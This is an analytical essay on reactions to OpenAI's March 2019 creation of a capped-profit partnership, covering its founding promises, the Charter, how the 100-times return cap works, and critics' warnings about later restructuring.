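# Reactions to OpenAI's 2019 change to a capped-profit company, and what became of the critics' warnings

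## What OpenAI promised in 2015 and changed in March 2019

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. On 11 March 2019 its leaders announced a second organisation, OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff and research and could raise money from investors. Investors could profit only up to a limit agreed in advance, and the nonprofit's board stayed in control. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company. The arrangement lasted, with changes, until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with a company that has ordinary, uncapped shares.

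People began arguing about the change the day OpenAI announced it. Much of the argument was about the founding statement of 2015, a 2018 statement of principles called the Charter, and the announcement itself.

### The founding promises

Greg Brockman, the first chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, signed OpenAI's founding statement of 11 December 2015. OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in whatever way would most benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders reasoned that researchers with no financial obligations could concentrate better on doing good. They added that as a nonprofit "our aim is to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". This aim rested on their view that nobody could say when human-level AI might come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a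 leading laboratory able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

The founders wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. The encouragement to publish did not require researchers to release everything. The founders also expected to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies.

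Donors had together committed $1 billion to OpenAI, and the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. The donors included OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, as well as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing arm.

The founding statement on OpenAI's website today differs slightly from the 2015 version. Conn (2015) reproduced the original text on the day in *OpenAI Announced*, where the founders want AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words. The current page stops at "as possible". The sentence already had the shorter ending when Kahn (2019) quoted it that July in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, so the edit was probably made before then. The change matters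 a little for judging the critics, because the founders had originally attached a safety condition to the spread of AI, and anyone who looked the statement up later would have missed it.

OpenAI made similar promises in its legal papers. The certificate of incorporation, which is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, describes a corporation "not organized for the private gain of any person". It irrevocably dedicates the charity's property to charitable purposes and forbids any of its income or assets from benefiting a private person. The certificate has a looser commitment to openness, under which the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the US tax authority in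 2016 that regularly sharing its research with the public was central to its mission, and stated in the same filing that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. The launch-day blog post's phrase about financial return also appears in the mission statements of OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2017, according to Fortune (2026).

An early version of OpenAI's "About" page, from when it had 60 staff, has the most exact wording on secrecy. OpenAI promised not to "keep information private for private benefit", but expected in the long run to create formal procedures for withholding technology for safety reasons. Whether withholding research was acceptable by that standard depended on the motive, which outsiders cannot easily check. This had become a practical problem by March 2019, because in February OpenAI had declined to release the full version of its text generator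 GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse.

### What the Charter added

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Sutskever told TNW (2018) that established norms existed for building a strong technical laboratory, but there was no real precedent for an organisation trying to make the long-term impact of such technology go well. The Charter was an attempt to write down some principles.

The OpenAI Charter stated the mission in the form OpenAI has used since: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its principles are grouped under four headings, on the distribution of benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. The first includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the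 legal obligation of someone who manages affairs on another's behalf, such as a trustee. Directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders.

In its most unusual commitment, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values and concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race that left no time for precautions.

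Other passages in the Charter pointed towards the 2019 change. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they expected to need "substantial resources", and that they would act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. They said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough on its own. Although they were then publishing most of their research, they expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". A careful reader of the Charter in 2018 could therefore tell that OpenAI would want far more money and would publish less, but nothing in it indicated that OpenAI would take on investors. The Charter does not promise that OpenAI will remain a nonprofit, and it omits the founding phrase about financial return.

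### The new company

OpenAI justified creating OpenAI LP by the cost of its work. The most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and OpenAI (2019) now expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, attracting and keeping staff, and building AI supercomputers. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission*, a companion post published the same day, that the new structure was specifically meant to raise more capital.

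Donors had been OpenAI's main source of money, and the charity could not sell shares to replace them. Its certificate of incorporation allowed it no capital stock and barred it from paying its income to private persons. OpenAI's leaders therefore set up a separate business under the charity, in which outsiders could hold a stake. LP stands for "limited partnership", not "limited profit". In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute to it and share the gains without running it. The charity was the general partner. Its legal name was OpenAI, Inc., but the announcement renamed it "OpenAI Nonprofit" for everyday use. The investors and employees were the limited partners.

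About 100 people worked for OpenAI LP at the time of the announcement, in capabilities, safety and policy groups. The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2020) first drafted the post *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* the day after the announcement. It listed the teams on the for-profit side as robotics, the video game Dota 2, language, safety and policy, which was nearly everything OpenAI was known for. The charity continued to govern the new company and kept the Scholars and Fellows educational programmes and some "policy initiatives". Irpan could not work out what these initiatives were, given that the policy team had moved.

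From that day, "OpenAI" officially meant the partnership. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) reported that OpenAI would cease to be a nonprofit. This was legally wrong, because the charity still existed and had kept its nonprofit status, but it was nearly right about where the work was done.

### How a capped return works

Each limited partner agreed on a cap with OpenAI before joining. An investor's cap was the amount invested times a "cap multiple," which was 100 for the first round of investors. That round included Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures.

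An investor keeps everything a stake earns up to a cap, which is the amount invested times a set multiple, and OpenAI Nonprofit receives anything above that. For an investor who put in $10 million, the example TechCrunch used, the cap is $1 billion. If the stake eventually earns $600 million, the investor keeps all of it. If it earns $3 billion, the investor receives $1 billion and the nonprofit receives the excess return of $2 billion.

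The cap multiple determines where the public share begins. At a multiple of 20, the same investor would stop at $200 million, and $2.8 billion of the $3 billion would go to the charity. OpenAI's leaders defended the multiple of 100 as "commensurate with the risks in front of us", but it applied only to the first investors, and they expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as the work progressed. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a later forum post whose writer had misunderstood the point, states that each later investor negotiated a separate cap. Employees' stakes were also capped, but the announcement doesn't give a figure for them.

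OpenAI's leaders expected that, if they succeeded, they would create "orders of magnitude more value" than they owed to investors and staff. Nearly all the money would then exceed the cap and go to the charity, but with more ordinary success none would. Whether returns could ever reach the cap of 100 times the investment became one of the main disputes of the following weeks. The announcement gave little detail about how the charity would use the money. TechCrunch understood that it would pay for educational programmes and advocacy. The leaders wrote only that they wanted most of the value to benefit everyone and that the cap was "an important first step".

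### Who was in charge

The board of OpenAI Nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI placed notices in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork.

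Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, says the nonprofit's control, the caps and the legal priority of safety over profit set OpenAI apart from conventional Silicon Valley start-ups. But in the announcement, the overriding duty is to the Charter, whose aims include leading capabilities as well as safety. A director could therefore have approved a very fast and expensive research programme without breaching the Charter.

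Three of the eight directors worked for the company: Altman as chief executive, Brockman as chairman and chief technology officer, and Sutskever as chief scientist. Four others were Hoffman; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Tasha McCauley. Sources disagree about the eighth. The announcement now on OpenAI's website lists Shivon Zilis, previously an adviser to OpenAI, but TechCrunch listed Sue Yoon on the day of the announcement. Musk had left the board in February 2018 and had no formal part in the new company.

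Loeber noticed, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, that OpenAI's homepage of 11 March 2019 and its tax filing for that year also list Yoon, and that Zilis first appears in the filing for 2020. Loeber wondered whether the announcement had been a mistake, but a later edit is more likely. Nonprofit Quarterly's list of directors matches the announcement almost word for word, including job titles, except that it lists Yoon where the announcement now lists Zilis.

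Someone seems to have altered one name on the page, so the rest is worth checking too. The opening paragraphs match a copy in Climateer Investing's *Elon Musk's OpenAI to Offer Securities* (2019), dated 19 March, and the main terms match those VentureBeat reported on the day of the announcement.

### Statements open to a later test

Some statements in the announcement were specific enough to check against later events. OpenAI's leaders wrote that day-to-day work was not changing, and that they could build the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". VentureBeat quoted the passage that day, which confirms that it was in the original announcement. The passage opens with "Today, we believe", so it describes their strategy in March 2019 rather than a pledge for later years. In the next sentence, the leaders said they hoped to work out how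 the company would create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Read plainly, this meant that investors might wait a very long time for any return.

The commitment to put the mission ahead of returns was firmer, because it was written into signed contracts. OpenAI's leaders also repeated the Charter's willingness to join forces with a rival, saying they would merge with an organisation that shared their values even if this meant reduced payouts to investors or none. But a clause that puts the mission first is tested only when the mission conflicts with returns, and its force then depends on whether directors without a financial stake can act on it. OpenAI presented the lower multiples for later rounds only as an expectation, with no figure or date.

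The leaders also left themselves room to change the structure. They hoped it would serve until the mission was complete, but wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". They said they were committed, "legally and personally", to the mission. The caps, the charity's claim to the excess and the voting rules were means to that end, and so open to revision. The announcement named nobody outside OpenAI who would have to consent to a revision.

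## March 2019: had OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission?

OpenAI's early critics mostly pointed out that the founders had said in 2015 they would work without any need to generate a financial return, but in 2019 were offering investors up to 100 times their money. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had broken its word, and some thought it had never meant what it said. Others, especially people who took the prospect of AGI seriously, thought OpenAI had little choice.

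### The first week's coverage

TechCrunch quoted the founding statement in its report of 11 March and commented that the statement left little room for interpretation. TechCrunch sympathised with people who complained that a need for profit would now inform OpenAI's decisions, and asked how OpenAI still differed from the giant corporations it had contrasted itself with. But TechCrunch also accepted that a nonprofit would struggle to outspend Google and Amazon, and expected OpenAI to go on publishing important papers. It thought OpenAI had lost some trust, because readers would now be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive" to OpenAI's work.

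Vice was harsher the next day. It said OpenAI now existed partly to enrich venture capitalists, and concluded that "we've never been able to rely on venture capitalists to better humanity". It found the change unsurprising given who had started OpenAI. Altman came from Y Combinator, which had invested in more than 1,400 for-profit companies, and Thiel was a principal investor in the data-mining company Palantir. Vice also doubted the goal of building AGI, which some experts consider a myth, and suggested that hype about AI would now serve OpenAI's financial interests.

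Most of Vice's evidence predated the change, though. The founders already had these careers when they set up the charity in 2015, so their careers count against the original OpenAI as much as against the new company. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune (2019) in July that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were forming a nonprofit for the good of mankind had been fooling themselves, and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". If Recht was right, OpenAI had no real mission to abandon.

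Futurism's *The AI Nonprofit Elon Musk Founded and Quit Is Now For-Profit* warned that OpenAI might come under pressure to earn revenue for its investors instead of keeping solely to its mission. Tech Brew's *OpenAI, You've Changed* (14 March 2019) also quoted the founding promise, but presented the reason for the change as obvious, since OpenAI faced much bigger competitors in Silicon Valley and rising ones in China, and "philanthropy only goes so far".

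Futurism wrote that OpenAI was now legally a for-profit company, and Tech Brew wrote that it was spinning off the nonprofit into a smaller division. Both descriptions were slightly wrong, and readers could easily have missed that the nonprofit's board was still in charge, which was OpenAI's main answer to its critics.

Ruth McCambridge made a more technical joke in Nonprofit Quarterly, in an item citing a Financial Times report of 11 March. She had read that only some of the directors could hold a financial interest, and suggested calling the arrangement "partial inurement". US tax law exempts a charity only if none of its earnings "inure" to (financially benefit) insiders such as directors. The ban has no minimum amount, so it covers partial inurement too.

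The joke isn't quite right about the law, because a charity may own part of a business whose other owners take profits, and the directors' stakes would be in the partnership, not in the charity. It works better as a comment on governance, since few charities need a rule limiting how many of their directors may profit from the work they oversee.

People also argued about the announcement on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It scored 269 points from readers' votes, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, compared with 426 for GPT-2 in February and 1,119 for Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July. The new structure seems to have attracted much less interest than the first very large sum it brought in, though votes don't measure how angry readers were.

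### From a promise to a profit motive

The critics' combined argument was that OpenAI had promised to be independent of profit, and that donors had given money and researchers had taken jobs partly because of that promise. The hope of profit, they argued, would now influence OpenAI's decisions, and having restructured once, OpenAI would find it easier to do so again.

OpenAI did make the promise, but as a statement of purpose rather than a contract. It could fairly say that the charity still existed and would own all returns above the caps. But the founders had also said in 2015 that researchers could focus better on doing good if they were free from financial obligations. If that was true, taking on investors in 2019 would make it harder for them to focus. OpenAI's leaders did not say in the announcement that the founders had been wrong, and they relied on the new contracts and voting rules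 to contain the problem.

In the post they published that day, Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company". They cited loggers who cut down rainforests and cigarette makers who get children smoking as examples of what companies do when nobody properly checks them. They meant this as a warning about AI, but it applies just as well to a new company that hopes to raise billions of dollars. They would presumably have answered that the nonprofit's board was the check.

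The critics had less evidence that anyone had relied on the promise. TechCrunch, Vice, Futurism and Nonprofit Quarterly named no donor or employee who claimed that OpenAI had misled them. One prominent donor, Hoffman, backed the new partnership through an investment by his foundation. Irpan described the complaint that it is good for nonprofit AI laboratories to exist and there was now one fewer. That complaint does not depend on anyone having relied on the promise, so it would stand even if every donor had consented to the change.

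Investors bought capped stakes in OpenAI LP rather than lending it money. The announcement set no date by which it had to pay them, and they had agreed that they might lose everything if the Charter required it. In that narrow sense, OpenAI still had no *need* to generate a return. But it planned to spend billions and expected to hold further rounds of investment, and later investors would want some prospect of profit. The pressure that Futurism predicted would therefore probably come more from prospective investors than from existing ones.

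The voting rules did little to counter this kind of pressure. A director with no financial stake could still approve a commercial project because the laboratory would otherwise run out of money, and could sincerely believe that this served the mission.

### Did OpenAI need the money?

Sutskever answered critics on Reddit on the day of the announcement. TechCrunch quoted his comment that OpenAI had no way of staying at the cutting edge of research, let alone building AGI, "without us massively increasing our compute investment". Compute is processing power, which OpenAI mostly rented from cloud companies.

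TechCrunch objected that researchers and computing were also expensive in 2015, if perhaps less so, and the founders had made their promise anyway. OpenAI's leaders gave a partial explanation in the announcement, writing that they had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". This is believable, since the founders' modest spending plans in 2015 show that they had not foreseen needing billions. Donations had also fallen far short, with only about $130 million raised by 2019. These facts explain why OpenAI's leaders changed their minds, but they don't settle whether the leaders were still bound by their promise, which Sutskever did not address in his comment.

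Oren Etzioni told Wired that he disagreed with the idea that a nonprofit could not compete. He ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. He said that if the bigger and better-funded organisation always won, IBM would still be number one.

The IBM example shows that money is not enough, which is consistent with Sutskever's claim that OpenAI could not succeed without it. Etzioni and OpenAI disagreed over how much a laboratory had to spend to stay competitive. Etzioni knew the subject from running a nonprofit, which also gave him a reason to want nonprofits to be viable. But a nonprofit could do good AI research on a modest budget and still be unable to build AGI first, the more expensive goal OpenAI had set itself.

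Changelog's *OpenAI creates a "capped-profit" to help build artificial general intelligence* recorded a similar objection, that OpenAI was misrepresenting money as the only barrier to AGI, or implying that it would develop AGI in a vacuum. The first charge is unfair, because OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the most dramatic systems used the most computing power "in addition to algorithmic innovations". The second is nearly as unfair, since OpenAI's leaders repeated their offer to merge with a rival to avoid a race.

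A bigger gap in Sutskever's reply is that OpenAI's need for money does not show that the money had to come from investors. Governments fund expensive science, and a gift of computing time was at least imaginable, since Amazon's cloud computing arm was among OpenAI's original donors. These sources might well have fallen short of billions of dollars, but OpenAI's leaders did not discuss them. They wrote only that no existing legal structure they knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. The cost of computing also does not explain why the first investors needed a cap as high as 100 times their investment.

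Four years later, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded part of the critics' point. Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023) records a talk he gave at Stanford in April 2023. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), which appears to be a clip from it, he says it would be preferable "in a certain meaningful sense" for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until its mission was complete. The obstacle was the cost of data centres. According to the summary published with the clip, the company would become a nonprofit again once it had paid what it owed investors and employees. Neither Vice nor TechCrunch had argued much more strongly than Sutskever did for staying a nonprofit.

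### What Jack Clark and the staff said

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told TechCrunch by email that Sutskever and Brockman were leading research and technology, with "Sam helping out on other aspects of management". This was a modest description of the role of Sam Altman, who was chief executive and had stepped down as chairman of Y Combinator days earlier. Clark added that they had all been working together for some time, so the change was not much of a shift internally.

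This was a reasonable answer to anyone who feared that financiers had taken over the laboratory. It did not answer TechCrunch's complaint, which was about incentives rather than a change of staff, because the same people may decide differently once they have to attract investors.

Clark also wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the change with everyone involved for over a year, and that it was not news to any of them. If this was accurate, OpenAI's leaders did not surprise their staff with the change. He did not say whether "everyone involved" included past donors, and it did not include the public.

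The discussions Clark mentioned began more than a year before 11 March 2019, so OpenAI's leaders were already considering some version of the change when they published the Charter in April 2018. They wrote in it that they would need substantial resources, but they did not mention investors. The discussions may have been vague at that stage, and organisations rarely announce plans they have not settled. But Clark's email, though he probably didn't intend this, would have given outsiders who felt misled in 2019 another reason to feel that way.

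Irpan noticed current and former employees posting about the change on Twitter. They described a lot of internal discussion beforehand, and all of them cautiously supported the change. He warned of "obvious sampling biases". Employees who disliked the plan had good reasons to keep quiet, and those who stayed could now receive what OpenAI called "startup-like equity". The support of former employees is better evidence because they had less to gain, though people who leave a company on good terms often continue to defend it. The posts suggest that OpenAI had not forced the change on an unwilling staff, but they have little bearing on its obligations to anyone else.

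### Two camps and a question of sincerity

Irpan wrote his post on 12 March but did not share it widely, because "lots of people were yelling" and he wanted to stay out of it. He published an edited version in 2020. He described his own reaction as "ehhhhhhhhh, okay". His post is probably the most useful account of the dispute from that week, partly because he was not firmly on either side.

According to Irpan, the people who felt betrayed had seen nonprofit status as a core principle of OpenAI, and without it they could not tell OpenAI from any other AI start-up trying to make quick money. The defenders, he wrote, mostly thought there was a serious chance of AGI in the near term, meaning perhaps 5% or more. They saw taking investors' money as a necessary evil, because OpenAI needed it to have a credible chance of building AGI, which would in turn give it a say when governments made policy.

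Some defenders had written blog posts explaining OpenAI's reasoning because they assumed critics had not understood it. Irpan thought this was a waste of effort, since the critics understood the argument but "they don't think OpenAI believes their own argument". They saw talk of AGI as a pretext for keeping the organisation solvent, and many had already suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2 a month earlier. Irpan attributed the disagreement to the typical mind fallacy, the assumption that other people think as you do. People who expected AGI soon and people who ruled it out for 50 years could not imagine that anyone sincerely held the opposite view.

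He did not think the sceptics were unreasonable. Nobody has to take a company at face value, and he assumed that people with long experience of machine learning had seen many firms mislead their investors. From outside, OpenAI looked much like those firms.

Irpan leaned towards believing OpenAI. He thought its decisions were consistent with expecting AGI fairly soon from a lot of computing power and a few new insights, and that its hiring would reinforce this belief, since the laboratory attracted researchers who expected AGI soon and put off those who did not. But that consistency is weak evidence, because a laboratory that was merely short of money would also say it needed more computers. The Charter's warning about needing substantial resources would be stronger evidence if OpenAI's leaders had written it before they thought of taking on investors, but Clark's email suggests that they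 had not.

Irpan had little stake in the argument about AGI. He estimated a 10% chance of it by 2045, and later moved that date to 2035. He saw no reason a for-profit company could not care about catastrophic risks ("You can't make money if you're dead"), but he granted in 2020 that profits make coordination between laboratories much harder.

He then said that if AGI came soon, it would be good that OpenAI had raised the money, because he trusted a company that already had a safety team. If it did not, he expected investors to lose their money and the world to get some interesting research. He left out the case in which OpenAI earned very large sums from products without having built AGI. Investors would have the most influence in that case, because they would have profits to protect while the mission was still unfinished.

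His account of the two camps also leaves out people who were worried because they took OpenAI's plan at face value. One was Ozzie Gooen, who drafted *Thoughts on the OpenAI Strategy* in December 2021, based on the terms announced in 2019. He reasoned that if OpenAI built AGI and came to dominate much of the economy, everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which in practice meant Altman, the senior leadership and perhaps the board. If DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AGI first, the gains would at least be spread across all of Google's shareholders.

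Gooen thought this outcome very unlikely, and he considered the people at OpenAI pretty altruistic. But he thought the danger came from the nonprofit's claim on the excess return, which OpenAI offered as proof that it had kept its mission. He could not find any account of how a handful of people would spend such a fortune for everyone's benefit. One can share that concern without doubting OpenAI's sincerity, and it is more urgent for anyone who expects AGI soon.

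### What would stop a second restructuring?

Irpan also relayed the critics' questions about what would prevent "further slides to for-profitness", whether the multiple of 100 could become 1,000, and whether the directors with stakes could use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. The critics he described also worried that, because culture changes gradually, OpenAI could turn into something it should not be without anyone being able to say when it happened.

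One restructuring probably makes another easier. Leaders who have already treated their organisation's legal form as a means to an end can do so again with less embarrassment. The change also created investors and employees who would gain from looser terms, a group OpenAI did not have when it was purely a charity. A second change is still not inevitable, since plenty of organisations restructure only once.

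OpenAI's announced rules put one real obstacle in the way of raising the caps. Raising them would put investors' interests in clear conflict with the mission, so only directors without financial stakes should have been able to vote on it. This safeguard depended on who those directors were, and the announcement did not explain how the board chose new members or who could remove them. OpenAI's leaders also reserved the right in the announcement to update the structure.

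Neither Sutskever nor Clark addressed this worry in the replies TechCrunch quoted, and Sutskever's reply arguably made it worse. If the cost of computing justified giving up a purely nonprofit structure in 2019, higher costs could later justify giving up the caps, and his argument set no limit on such changes.

In April 2019, Martin Levine argued in Nonprofit Quarterly that OpenAI had changed its structure without any safeguard for its future mission, and had left its own board, not the community, to judge what was good for the public. He concluded that OpenAI should give up its nonprofit status. His claim that there were "no assurances" was too strong, because OpenAI had signed contracts and adopted voting rules, but he was right that OpenAI's own board would apply them. Neither he nor OpenAI mentioned the state attorneys general, who supervise charities in the United States and can act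 if one misuses its assets.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had restructured again, according to its *Our structure*. The for-profit company was now a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The new company had no profit cap, not even a cap of 1,000, which had worried the critics Irpan described.

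## March 2019: was a cap of 100 times the investment a real limit?

OpenAI's leaders presented the cap as a limit on what investors could take, but a $10 million investment would reach it only at $1 billion in returns. TechCrunch could see why some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only. Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* used the same $10 million example years later. The Observer wrote more bluntly that the cap was "so high that it might as well not exist", a line that *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) quotes.

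TechCrunch thought OpenAI could have met many of the same goals with a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment, which would still have allowed huge returns without making the profits look unlimited in practice.

TechCrunch doubted that the cap would limit anyone, but a Hacker News commenter, whom Karen Hao later quoted in MIT Technology Review, worried about what sort of company OpenAI would have become by the time returns reached the cap. The commenter estimated that Google's early investors had made about 20 times their money, and asked how OpenAI could hope to return far more than that while promising in its Charter not to "unduly concentrate power".

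### When a cap takes effect

Whether investors ever reach a cap depends on more than the multiple. It also depends on what the company was worth when they bought in, and on dilution, which is the shrinking of existing stakes when a company issues new ones. If *m* is the cap multiple, *V₀* the company's value at the time of the investment, and *r* the fraction of the original stake that the investor still has after dilution, the stake reaches its cap when the company is worth

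$$V = \frac{m \times V_0}{r}$$

The announcement gave no valuation for OpenAI LP, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the company was worth $1 billion when the first investors joined, and one of them bought 1% of it for $10 million. The cap limits that investor's return to $1 billion. Without dilution, the 1% stake is worth that much when the company is worth $100 billion. If OpenAI later issues enough new stakes to cut the 1% to 0.5%, the company has to be worth $200 billion for the investor to reach the cap. Investors in the same round reach the cap at the same company valuation, however much they invested.

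| Cap multiple | Company value at the cap, no dilution | Company value at the cap, stake halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 20 | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 100 | $100 billion | $200 billion |

*Illustrative figures, assuming an entry value of $1 billion.*

A company worth $200 billion would have been among the most valuable in the United States in 2019. OpenAI LP had about 100 staff, no commercial products and no plan to work on any, so people could reasonably doubt that it would become that valuable.

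For simplicity, the formula treats a capped stake as an ordinary share until it reaches the cap, and it uses the company's value as a stand-in for money paid out. A stake can be worth $1 billion on paper before OpenAI has paid its owner anything, so investors would probably reach the cap in cash long after they reached it on paper.

OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. But under the formula, new investors' caps take effect no earlier than the old ones if the company's value rises as fast as its multiples fall. For example, a multiple of 10 for someone who invests when the company is worth $20 billion takes effect when it is worth $200 billion. The first investors' cap of 100 takes effect at the same value if dilution has halved their stakes.

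### How 100 compares with famous investments

Irpan thought early investors in "a really good startup" made about 100 times their money, and those in "a stupidly amazing startup" made more. This seems about right. Peter Thiel, one of OpenAI's original donors, put $500,000 into Facebook in 2004 and later sold most of his stake for more than $1 billion, over 2,000 times his money. The most profitable venture investments have returned 1,000 to 10,000 times the original sum.

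The Hacker News commenter's figure for Google was too low for its earliest backers. A return of about 20 times is closer to what people who bought shares when Google went public in 2004 had made by 2019. The two venture capital firms that each invested $12.5 million in 1999 had stakes worth nearly $2 billion apiece at the 2004 offering price, or about 150 times their money.

A cap of 100 times would therefore have cost Thiel and Google's venture investors a good deal, so some investors had earned more than such a cap would allow. But a small company can grow 100-fold much more easily than a large one. Thiel's investment valued Facebook at about $5 million, and plenty of start-ups reach 100 times that, or $500 million. On the illustrative figures above, OpenAI had to be worth 200 times that $500 million before its cap took effect, even without dilution. Facebook and Google are also famous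 successes, and most early investments in start-ups return far less than 100 times the money invested.

### Would 10 or 20 have been enough?

OpenAI's leaders had justified the multiple of 100 only by citing the risks, and had not published a calculation. TechCrunch described it as an incentive for investors willing to take on more risk than those in later rounds. Sutskever similarly said in his 2023 talk, transcribed by STVP, that earlier investors get higher caps because it takes a larger cap to attract them.

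A rough calculation suggests they had a point. Suppose an investor expects to receive the full cap if OpenAI builds AGI and nothing if it does not. To expect to break even, the investor must think the chance of success is at least 1% with a cap of 100 times the investment, 5% with a cap of 20 times, and 10% with a cap of 10 times. The defenders Irpan described put the chance of near-term AGI at perhaps 5% or more. With a cap of 20 times, an investor who put it at 5% would expect only to get the money back, with nothing extra for waiting.

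Investors could face a long wait for a return. When Irpan first drafted his post, he estimated a 10% chance of AGI by 2045. Over those 26 years, a return of 100 times works out to about 19% a year, 20 times to about 12%, and 10 times to about 9%. The last is roughly what US stocks have returned over the long run, at far lower risk. An investor who believed OpenAI's leaders when they said they would work out how to make money only after building safe AGI might well have refused a cap of 10 times.

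This calculation leaves out the chance that OpenAI would do moderately well without AGI, which would have made a lower cap easier to accept. Investors who never expected to reach the cap would also have lost little by agreeing to a lower one. The calculation supports a multiple well above 10, but not 100 in particular. Since OpenAI negotiated the caps, 100 may have been what the first investors insisted on.

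### Three ways for a cap to be cosmetic

People who thought the cap was not a real limit had at least three complaints. Some thought no investor would ever reach it, some thought it amounted to advertising implausible returns, and some expected OpenAI to change it.

Critics who said nobody would reach the cap were forecasting OpenAI's future value. If they were right, the nonprofit would never receive any returns above the cap, and investors would be in the same financial position as shareholders in any other start-up. Only the board's control and the duty to the Charter would distinguish OpenAI LP from an ordinary company.

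In 2023 Sutskever defended the cap by comparing a capped stake to a bond. Once OpenAI had paid it out, he said, the stake would be gone, so OpenAI had a "finite obligation" to investors, whereas a normal company has an infinite one. He thought it was "not at all inconceivable" that OpenAI would finish paying at around the time AI began to disrupt the economy on a large scale. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a bond usually has a payment date and a fixed sum that the borrower owes whether or not business is good, and OpenAI's investors had no such guarantee. If OpenAI never earned enough to reach the cap, the cap would make no difference.

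A better defence is that the cap was meant for extreme success. Gooen pointed out in *Thoughts on the OpenAI Strategy* that it more or less counted as a "windfall clause", an idea from earlier academic work in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Nobody expects such a promise to cost much in an ordinary year. But this does not answer TechCrunch, because a cap of 20 times the investment would have covered extreme success too, along with a good deal of ordinary success. If OpenAI had become a very good business and returned 30 times the first investors' money, those investors would have kept all of it under the cap of 100.

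The forecast turned out to be too pessimistic. By October 2025, when OpenAI dropped the caps, its valuation was about $500 billion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. On the illustrative figures above, a first-round investor's stake would by then have been worth well above the cap on paper, even after dilution had halved the stake.

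Critics who saw the cap as advertising complained that people would hear "100 times" as a prediction. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of Hao's 2020 investigation for MIT Technology Review, reported that critics called the limit a ploy to promote expectations of exaggerated returns. TechCrunch had made a similar joke on the first day, comparing the offer to great terms on Martian real estate, and left open whether OpenAI's leaders were "confidence workers, or merely confident ones".

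The complaint makes more sense as a point about publicity than it does literally, because an ordinary share has no cap on returns and OpenAI was offering investors less than that. Few founders could announce that they expected to return 100 times an investment without being laughed at, but OpenAI's leaders could publicize the number by calling it a limit.

Professional investors such as Khosla Ventures were unlikely to be misled by the number 100. The paperwork stated that they might lose their whole investment if the company put its Charter first, and a later version added that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. Prospective employees were probably easier to impress. OpenAI's leaders had said they wanted to attract staff with "startup-like equity", and a talented AI researcher may know very little about how seldom start-up shares pay off. Still, the number 100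 probably raised expectations less than the leaders' claim that they would create "orders of magnitude more value" than they owed.

Irpan's question about whether 100 might become 1,000 was one form of the complaint that OpenAI could change the cap. A rule that raised the cap automatically every year would have the same effect without renegotiation. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* mentions reports of such a rule, with increases of 20% a year from 2025, which would double the cap in less than four years.

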